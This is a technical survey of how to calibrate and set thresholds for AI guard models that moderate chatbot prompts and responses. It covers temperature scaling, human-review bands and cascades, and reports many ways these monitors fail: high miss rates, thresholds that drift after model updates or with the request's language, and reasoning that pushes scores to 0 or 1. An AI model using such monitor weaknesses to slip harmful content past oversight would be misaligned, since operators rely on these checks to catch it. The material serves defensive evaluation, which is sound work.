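Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this fit has a single solution as long as the labelled set contains at least one wrong verdict. Without one, the fit pushes T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. A small set can easily lack wrong verdicts by chance, since a classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 items. One safeguard they suggest is requiring T to be at least 1.

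Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest or, with two labels, which message has the larger d. Verdicts and ranking therefore stay the same, as in the first section's example of halving the logits. With three or more labels, the verdicts still don't change, but the ranking of items by confidence can. For example, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 0.79, and logits of 1.2, 0 and −20 give 0.77. With T = 4, these become 0.45 and 0.57.

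### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A single temperature can't correct a classifier whose "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts need different adjustments. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of benign prompts and missed 60.9% of harmful ones. The dataset has 971 benign and 754 harmful prompts, so about 93% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were right, but only about 67% of its "safe" verdicts were.

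Platt scaling adds a constant to handle this:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × d + c)))

Software fits both w and c on labelled data. Temperature scaling is the special case where w is 1/T and c is zero. Suppose Llama Guard's logit differences were all either 4 or −4. A w of 0.41 and a c of 0.94 would then give its "unsafe" verdicts a confidence of 0.93 and its "safe" verdicts 0.67. The constant c also moves the logit difference at which the score crosses 0.5 from 0 to about −2.3, so any messages between those two values would change from "safe" to "unsafe". The ranking of messages by score doesn't change as long as w is positive.

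Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases. If six items, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the true labels benign, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful, then the third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both a probability of 0.5. It assigns 0 to the first two and 1 to the last two. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the ranking, but it needs more data than the formula does. In this example, it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only two items each. It also creates ties, which leave fewer possible thresholds.

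Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective method for calibrating image and document classifiers, even compared with more flexible methods. Platt scaling is better suited to a guard model that mostly errs in one direction.

### Corrections tested on guard models

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, contextual calibration (which corrects for the model's score on an empty input) and batch calibration (which corrects for its average score over a batch). They concluded that contextual calibration worked best for classifying prompts because it lowered average ECE for five of the six guard models. That average includes two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where moving every score towards "unsafe" is bound to help. The table compares the published averages with averages over the other five datasets, calculated from the paper's results.

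| Guard model | All seven, uncorrected | All seven, contextual | Five mixed sets, uncorrected | Five, temperature | Five, contextual | Five, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.171 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 0.202 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.215 |
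| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.157 | 0.192 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.168 | 0.337 | 0.187 |

Contextual calibration is risky and helps only two guards on the mixed datasets. When the input is a blank space, WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every message. This correction lowers WildGuard's ECE to almost zero on the all-harmful sets but raises it from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation data. Batch calibration can instead worsen calibration on all-harmful data, and on one such set it raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.063 to 0.306.

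Temperature scaling was the safest of the three methods, but its gains were small. For responses, it lowered average ECE for eight of the nine guards, usually by less than 0.04. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. The XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts from 0.286 to 0.260, while a temperature fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered it to 0.199. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a case on multiple-choice questions in which a temperature from another domain raised a Llama model's ECE from 0.178 to 0.251.

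### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares general-purpose models and guards on the same items. The benchmark combines seven datasets: BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. Each contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. General-purpose models choose A to flag an item or B not to, and the token score comes from the probabilities of the two letters. The table shows the six main models. The last two columns give the fitted temperature and the ECE after scaling, both averaged over 20 random splits of the items into fitting and test halves.

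| Model | FPR | Miss rate | ECE | ECE, harmful | ECE, benign | T | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
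| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo still had almost the lowest ECE, so a model with a low ECE can be a poor moderator. Calibration measured separately on harmful and benign items reflects each model's main type of error. Llama's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items but very poorly calibrated on benign ones.

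In Hu's tests, temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than in Liu and colleagues' tests, probably because Hu fitted each temperature on items from the same seven datasets as the test items. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token score before scaling, but a higher one afterwards for every model except OLMo.

Hu then simulated human review by removing the 50% of items with the lowest confidence. The error rate on the remaining items was 4.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, down from 13.6% on all items. For Gemma it fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, and for OLMo from 32.2% to 24.7%. Reviewers would see about 84% of Qwen 32B's errors but only 62% of OLMo's, compared with 50% if they reviewed a random half of the items.

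The guard comparison leaves out Ethics, which tests moral judgement and not content safety.

| Model | FPR | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guards had a lower FPR and ECE than the average for the general-purpose models, although Llama 3.1 8B worsens that average. WildGuard and Aegis were also trained on data that overlaps with the datasets of the same names. Without those datasets, the guards' average ECE was 0.13. ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

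Hu also estimated which model would have the lowest expected cost at different rates of harmful content. If false alarms and misses are weighted equally, OLMo has the lowest expected cost of the general models when at most 5% of items are harmful. At 5%, its expected cost is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.12 per item. Flagging nothing would have an expected cost of only 0.05, so OLMo's ranking reflects the other models' false alarms more than its own merits.

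The error rates also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the two letters, Llama's FPR on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the policy instead lowered it to 49%. On Ethics, OLMo missed 80% of harmful items before the swap. After the swap, it missed 2% but flagged 73% of benign items. The 85% figure therefore describes Llama 3.1 8B with one prompt.

About 200 items per dataset is enough to establish differences this large, but not to check calibration at very high scores. The items are all in English, with no breakdown by dialect or social group. The six main models are small by current standards and date mostly from 2024. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, had false positive rates below 10% but still missed 25% and 19% of harmful items.

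### Correcting for prevalence

Scores calibrated on balanced data are far too high for traffic in which harmful content is rare. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is harmful equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the item. If only the share of harmful items changes, the evidence stays the same and the new odds are

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

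where π is the share of harmful items in the calibration data and π′ is the share in real traffic. On balanced data, a calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If 1% of real messages are harmful, the correction divides these odds by 99, which gives 0.19 and a probability of 0.19 / 1.19 = 0.16. About five in six messages with that score would be harmless.

The correction subtracts ln 99, or 4.6, from the logit difference, so it works like the constant in Platt scaling. It has to come after temperature scaling. With a logit difference of 4 and T = 4, scaling gives 1, subtracting 4.6 gives −3.6, and the probability is 0.03. Subtracting before scaling would give a probability of 0.46.

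At this prevalence, differences between scores near the top of the scale matter most. A balanced score of 0.99 becomes 0.50, while 0.999 becomes 0.91. Distinguishing one error in a hundred from one in a thousand would take thousands of labelled items with scores in that range.

The formula also assumes that the harmful messages in the test set are like the harmful messages in real use, and that the same is true of benign messages. Benign messages may not meet this assumption, because many benchmarks deliberately include benign items that resemble harmful ones, and these are probably less common in ordinary traffic. An operator who can label a large enough random sample of real messages can fit Platt scaling to that sample and needs no separate correction for prevalence.

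## Setting thresholds and sending cases to human review

A classifier that returns only a label has already applied a threshold. Greedy decoding picks whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" is more likely, so it flags a message when the score for "unsafe" is above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold minimises the number of mistakes, but it treats a missed threat and a wrongly blocked joke as equally bad. An operator who has the score can choose a threshold that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is, and can send uncertain cases to a person.

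### The threshold that the costs imply

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost λ, and let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Flagging the message costs 1 − p on average, because the flag is wrong with that probability. Passing it costs λp. Flagging is at least as cheap when

1 − p ≤ λp, or equivalently p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the operator should flag many messages that are probably harmless. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 0.91.

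The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a classifier is overconfident and its logit differences should be divided by 4. At a logit difference of −9.2, the corrected score is 0.09 but the uncorrected score is 0.0001. An operator who applied the 0.09 threshold to the uncorrected scores would let through every message with a difference between −9.2 and −2.3, although these messages have a 9% to 36% chance of being harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, using the uncorrected scores would have no effect, since temperature scaling does not change a score of 0.5.

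Kumar proves that if the probabilities are off by e on average, the rule's average loss per message is at most (1 + λ)e higher than it would be with perfect probabilities. With λ = 10 and e = 0.02, this limit is 0.22. That isn't very reassuring when 1% of messages are harmful, because passing every message would give an average loss of only 0.10. The error e compares each score with the true probability for that message. ECE averages over groups of messages, so it can be much smaller than e.

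An operator with enough labelled messages can skip the formula, try many thresholds on those messages, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This doesn't require calibrated scores.

### A budget for false positives

Operators often find it hard to quantify the harm of missing a harmful message, but easier to say how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can then score a set of benign messages, set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it, and measure recall on harmful messages at that threshold. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because this method depends only on how they rank the messages.

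A threshold set to meet a limit on false positives can be unreliable because very few messages determine it. A 1% limit allows one false alarm in 100 benign messages, so a single unusual or mislabelled message can decide where the threshold goes. A filter with a true false-positive rate of 1% would flag none of the 100 about 37% of the time. On 1,000 benign messages, it would flag ten on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 10,000 benign messages.

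Published false positive rates can be based on just as little data. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026), a study of a guard for legal and compliance questions, reports a rate of 0.42%. This is one false alarm among 238 benign questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets the threshold by rank and accounts for sample size. Suppose a filter flags a new message only if it scores higher than all 100 benign messages in the calibration set. If the new message is also benign and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties, the chance that it ranks first is 1/101, just under 1%. For a maximum false-positive rate α and n benign messages, the threshold is the k-th lowest benign score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With fewer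 than 99 benign messages, no threshold of this kind can guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. A message whose set contains both "safe" and "unsafe" is a natural candidate for human review. The guarantee holds even for a useless classifier, but most of the sets would then contain both labels.

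It is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 100 benign messages, there is a 13% chance that the resulting threshold has a true FPR above 2%. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, the operator needs at least 299 benign messages and a threshold above all their scores. Even then, the rate could be much higher for one language or topic than for another.

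The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration messages together with the new ones wouldn't change their statistics. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that scores recorded before a model update may not satisfy this kind of assumption. A similar guarantee on recall would need harmful messages that resemble future ones, and that resemblance is doubtful when attackers change their methods.

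### Why a threshold may not carry over

A threshold chosen on curated test prompts can flag far more harmless messages from real users than intended. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors that read a chatbot's internal activations. They set thresholds to allow a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real users' benign prompts from ToxicChat. One detector's false-positive rate on those prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. Sampling error alone would rarely push it above about 9%.

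In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold for text-similarity guardrails gave no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

The same problem affects guard models. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested four of them on cases of regulatory compliance, such as a company keeping personal data for too long. At their default thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of violations. Sadhu and colleagues then reset each threshold using ten labelled pairs of compliant and violating texts.

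| Guard model | F1, shipped threshold | F1, reset threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.158 | 0.804 | 0.908 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.124 | 0.715 | 0.875 |
| HarmBench 7B | 0.094 | 0.656 | 0.735 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.265 | 0.580 | 0.749 |

Qwen3Guard already ranked the texts well and only needed a different threshold. The other recoveries are less impressive than they look, because half the texts are violations and flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.667. WildGuard barely beats that score, and the last two models don't reach it. A new threshold also doesn't make a guard apply the rule, since deleting the rule or replacing it with another left the guards' accuracy unchanged.

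Rewording the prompt can also shift the effective threshold, as the section on prompt wording explained. The language of the request matters too, at least for smaller models. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 steps taken by AI agents, translating only the user's request and keeping the decision rule fixed. With requests in Amharic, the FPR of Nemotron 3.5 30B rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the recall of Nemotron Nano 9B fell by 7.4 points. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed, but Gemini gave the same verdicts even when the request was missing, which explains its stability. Translation may have changed how the guards ranked the steps as well as the level of their scores, so setting a separate threshold for each language might not fully correct the effect.

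A model update can change a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) at a fixed threshold while barely changing its AUROC. Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% FPR on probes, which are linear classifiers that read a language model's activations, and then updated the underlying model. In 11 of 18 tests, the FPR at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so a team that checks only AUROC after an update would miss these shifts. Rescoring a stored set of benign prompts and resetting the threshold brought the FPR back to its target in all nine tests of the study's first phase, with no new labelling. Generative classifiers' token scores also come from a model that may change, so it makes sense to rescore benign prompts after an update for them too.

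### Thresholds for categories and levels of strictness

Mistakes are more serious for some kinds of harm than for others. If missing a request for weapons instructions is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for that category is about 0.01, while the threshold for mild insults might stay at 0.5. However, false alarms add up across categories. Fourteen categories with a 1% false positive rate each would together flag about 13% of benign messages if their errors were independent, and 14% if their errors never overlapped.

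Setting a separate threshold for each label requires positive examples of each label. Kumar used 200 labelled texts to choose among a single threshold, separate thresholds for each label, and a threshold that matches the average number of labels per text. In a set of that size, a category that applies to 2% of texts would have about four positive examples, too few to set a threshold with any precision.

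An operator may also want to change how strict the whole policy is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with five severity levels, from benign to extreme. A strict policy allows only benign content, while a loose one forbids only the top two levels. Even with a separate threshold on the token score for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

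Part of that drop comes from the benchmark's design, because forbidden items make up half of the test set under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. The F1 of a classifier with 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate under both policies would fall from 0.87 to 0.79. The rest of the drop probably reflects a limitation of token scores. They measure how likely a message is to break the policy, so a mild but obvious insult can score higher than an ambiguous threat, and no threshold can reverse that order. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a model to write a severity score from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies.

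Qwen3Guard has a simpler way to adjust strictness, a third label called "controversial" between "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The Qwen team created most of these labels automatically. They split the training data in two and trained a pair of models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks items near the models' decision boundary, which may not be the ones that people disagree about.

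Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, which gives the operator two operating points. Neither mode is better on every benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on ToxicChat was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, but on Aegis it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode did better on each one. Using one mode for all seven gives an average of 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of the best competing guard, PolyGuard. An operator who can't tell in advance which mode suits their traffic should expect performance closer to the single-mode averages.

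### Two thresholds with a review band

The operator could also send every "controversial" item to a person. With a numerical score, the equivalent is a pair of thresholds with a review band between them. Let a review cost r, including the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Review is the cheapest option when r is less than both λp and 1 − p, which means

r / λ < p < 1 − r

The table gives the band when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

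| Cost of a review, in false alarms | Pass automatically | Review | Flag automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.005 | 0.005–0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 0.2 | below 0.02 | 0.02–0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.5 | below 0.05 | 0.05–0.50 | above 0.50 |
| 0.91 or more | below 0.09 | none | from 0.09 |

A low review cost, r, widens the band of scores sent to human review, but the lower threshold then depends on the difference between scores such as 0.005 and 0.02, and scores this low are hard to calibrate. If the band contains more messages than the reviewers can handle, the operator can raise r until the workload fits.

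A risk–coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes as more items go to human review. Coverage is the share of items that the system decides by itself, and risk is its error rate on those items. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model answered 87.7% of 300 questions at one confidence threshold and got 17.9% of those wrong. At a higher threshold, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong. When the model saw only 6 video frames instead of 18, nearly the same threshold as the higher one still gave a risk of about 9%, but coverage fell to 53.7%, so the share of questions left for a person rose from 36% to 46%.

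Risk can be misleading when harmful messages are rare. If they make up 1% of traffic, a classifier that labels every message safe has a risk of only 1% at full coverage, even though it misses every harmful message. Moderation therefore needs separate curves for misses and false alarms.

### Learning when to escalate

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to estimate a calibrated probability that a language model's moderation verdict is right. Items below a threshold go to a person. The language model answers with a single digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 for too little evidence, and 3 for an unclear policy. The second model is a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small. Its inputs, taken from the same answer, include the entropy of the token probabilities, the margin between the top two, the stated confidence,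 and whether the answer was 2 or 3. The last input also helps with routing, since a 2 should go to an experienced reviewer and a 3 means the policy needs rewriting.

On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the second model separated GPT-4o mini's right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the margin alone. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error and report that using the second model instead of the margin reduced the expected cost from $132 to $38.

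That comparison overstates the saving because their cost formula counts each caught error twice. It removes the error from the total for missed errors, then also subtracts its cost. The number of errors caught can be worked out from the published F1 scores and review counts. The last column gives the cost without the extra subtraction, in units of one missed error.

| Policy | Items reviewed, of about 900 | Errors caught, of 150 | Published cost | Cost without the extra credit |
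|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Review when the margin is small | 331 | 117 | $132 | 245 |
| Review when the second model predicts an error | 148 | 105 | $38 | 140 |

The second model is clearly better at finding errors. It caught 70% of them while sending 16% of items to review, and most of the items it sent were real errors. But at this price for a review, it saves only about 7% compared with no review. The saving is small because, by the band formula, review is worthwhile only when it costs less than half as much as an error, assuming misses and false alarms cost the same. If all the verdicts on the 148 items were a plain yes or no, reversing them without human review would have left about 88 errors. Review would be much more worthwhile if reviewers cost less or errors cost more.

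The method also needs labelled data, about 3,500 training examples in this study. Bachar and colleagues removed many correct verdicts to balance the classes, so in live traffic a smaller share of the escalated items would be errors. On a second dataset of 1,500 short videos, the published cost fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o mini but hardly changed for Qwen 3 14B or Llama 3.2 11B.

Some cases deserve review because people disagree about them, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave GPT-5.4 nano five roles, such as focusing on harm or on free expression, and compared the five verdicts and their justifications. On 1,000 social media comments, the pattern of agreement predicted which comments divided human annotators (AUROC 0.72) better than the split of votes alone (0.66) or one model's stated confidence (0.61). The method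 takes five model calls per case, so it makes most sense for cases that a check using fewer calls has already flagged.

### Cascades

In a cascade, the reviewer is a larger model. A small classifier handles every message and passes on only those where its confidence is below a threshold. If the small model takes time c₁, the large model takes c₂, and the small model passes on a share f of messages, the average time is c₁ + f × c₂. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) proposes a small encoder as the first stage, which takes 0.019 seconds per request, compared with 0.744 for WildGuard. If the encoder passed on 10% of messages to WildGuard, the average would be 0.093 seconds, one eighth of WildGuard's time alone.

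A cascade can be slower than its larger model alone. The first stage of Chen's cascade runs on an ordinary processor and handled 123 of 130 test queries at a confidence threshold of 0.70, leaving seven for a 322-million-parameter model on an accelerator chip. This saves accelerator capacity, but the cascade took 41.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 21.8 for the larger model alone.

If the smaller model calls a harmful message safe with 0.99 confidence, the message never reaches the larger model. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for passing messages on, and the operator has to check a random sample of the messages it clears. The second stage can also miss harmful messages. If the first stage passes on 98% of harmful messages and the second catches 90% of those, overall recall is 88%. A second stage that reasons before giving its verdict may miss more under strict limits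 on false positives, as the next section describes.

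## Effects of reasoning before the verdict

A reasoning classifier writes an argument about the message before giving a verdict. The software reads the token score at the verdict, when the model's input contains the whole argument. Reasoning often makes verdicts more accurate, but it tends to push the scores towards 0 and 1, which makes it hard to find a threshold with a low false positive rate.

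### What the score measures after an argument

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car. If the model first writes that answering could help a thief and that the request is therefore unsafe, it will almost certainly output the label "unsafe", even if it could also have written that drivers often lock their keys inside.

Let x be the message and r the argument. The software reads P(unsafe | x, r), but the model's uncertainty about the message is an average over all the arguments it might have written:

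P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r), over all arguments r

When a model reasons before its verdict, the score mostly measures whether the label agrees with the argument the model just wrote. If 70% of the arguments it could write lead to a score of 0.99 and the other 30% to 0.01, the average is about 0.70, but a single run returns either 0.99 or 0.01.

Training probably strengthens this effect. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guard models on about 127,000 examples with arguments written by GPT-4o. They gave GPT-4o the correct label for each example and told it to keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. The training data should therefore contain very few arguments that support one label but are followed by the other, so a model minimises its loss by assigning a probability near 1 to the label the argument supports. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien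 (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, also showed the correct labels to the model that wrote their training arguments. A guard's verdict can still contradict its argument, and *ConsisGuard* (2026) uses a second model to score how well the verdict follows from the argument.

### Recall at a low false positive rate

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, tested the effect of reasoning on labelling prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and on hallucination detection, where the model checks whether a source text supports an answer. The study used five standard Llama and Qwen models, three models built to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1), and three fine-tuned classifiers.

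The standard models received instructions either to reason before giving the label or to give the label alone. An empty pair of thinking tags switched off reasoning in the models that reason by default. With or without reasoning, the software then supplied the opening of a JSON label field and compared the logits of the two labels.

The table shows average results on nine safety datasets for Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the GuardReasoner data.

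| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Reasoning lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19 of the study's combinations of model and task, but raised accuracy in 16 of them. These losses in recall ranged from about 1 to 26 percentage points.

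The accuracy gain on safety may come partly from where the 0.5 threshold falls. On OpenAI's moderation data, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered its AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921. A better threshold might produce much of that accuracy gain without reasoning. The case for reasoning is stronger in hallucination detection, where it raised AUROC for seven of the ten models.

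To see how the scores became extreme, Chegini and colleagues cut the argument off after each token and read the score. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, Llama 3 8B's score for "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the argument went on. Averaged over all false positives, the score rose steadily to nearly 100%. The average includes only items that the model ended up flagging, which guarantees final scores above 50% but doesn't explain why they came so close to 100%.

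Reasoning can reduce the number of false alarms but make the remaining ones harder to remove. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added 63 new ones, leaving 453. If the remaining false alarms score as high as correctly flagged unsafe items, raising the threshold to remove them also removes correct flags.

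With reasoning, the fine-tuned model's scores on ToxicChat retained little ranking information. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 6.7% of benign prompts and 88.4% of harmful ones. If the scores above 0.5 were in random order, cutting the false positive rate to 1% would reduce recall to about 13% (88.4 / 6.7). Actual recall was 27.3%, so the order still carried some information, but recall at the same false positive rate was 63.0% without reasoning.

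### Stated confidence and averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared this number with the token score from the same prompt. The table gives average recall on the safety datasets at a 1% FPR.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the results from stated confidence, but recall was still zero on four of the nine datasets, compared with five without reasoning. This can happen because models use so few confidence values. If more than 1% of benign messages get an "unsafe" verdict with a confidence of 100, the only threshold that keeps false positives within the 1% limit flags nothing.

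Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped the reasoning mode. On ToxicChat, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1%. The mode without reasoning still did better overall.

Averaging the token scores from the two modes was a more effective remedy. If two messages both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.90 and 0.30 without it, their averages are 0.945 and 0.645, so the direct scores help separate messages that score almost the same with reasoning. For hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, averaging matched or beat the better mode on each dataset. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average.

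On safety, averaging mostly combined the accuracy of one mode with the recall of the other:

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, average | Recall at 1% FPR, direct | Recall, reasoning | Recall, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 67.2% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 79.0% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
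| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

For a filter with a 1% limit on false positives, the average is little better than the direct score and requires a full reasoning run.

### Scores at zero or one

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports even more extreme scores for GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner that also takes images. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. The guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

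Na compared it with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that gives a probability of harm in one pass without generating any text. ResponseGuard's ECE was 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. ResponseGuard's F1 was slightly higher than the other model's on chatbot responses (77.3 against 76.6) and lower on user prompts (75.9 against 78.7), mainly because of prompts with images.

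The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because ResponseGuard also has a different underlying model and a trained output layer. Reasoning doesn't always accompany poor calibration. In Hu's Safety-Flag study, a model distilled from a reasoning model was comparatively well calibrated.

Temperature scaling can't separate scores that the software has rounded to exactly zero or one, but storing the difference between the logits avoids ties that come only from rounding.

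### Sampling several arguments

If the scores were extreme only because each verdict followed one of many possible arguments, averaging verdicts over several arguments would restore a graded score. In the locked-car example, about seven in ten arguments would lead to "unsafe".

This works fairly well on some other tasks. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced voting over several arguments and reports better calibration and higher accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense questions, with most of the accuracy gain coming from the first five or ten samples. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts an argument partway through, regenerates the rest, and reports that correct answers in mathematics and science reappeared more often than wrong ones. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) sampled eight judgments on each of 910 records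 of web agents' actions, and calibrating the proportions gave more balanced scores and better results.

Trained guards vary much less. When Na resampled GuardReasoner-VL's arguments five times per item, two arguments for the same item led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. At these rates, no more than about 6% of text items and 20% of image items would get a mixed vote from five arguments, and the rest would still score exactly 0 or 1. The bound holds because, if an item's chance of an "unsafe" verdict is p, two arguments disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and five are not unanimous with probability 5p(1 − p)[1 − p(1 − p)], which is at most 2.5 times as large.

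Nearly all the arguments this guard might write for an item lead to the same verdict, even when that verdict is wrong, so reading a single argument explains only a small part of the problem.

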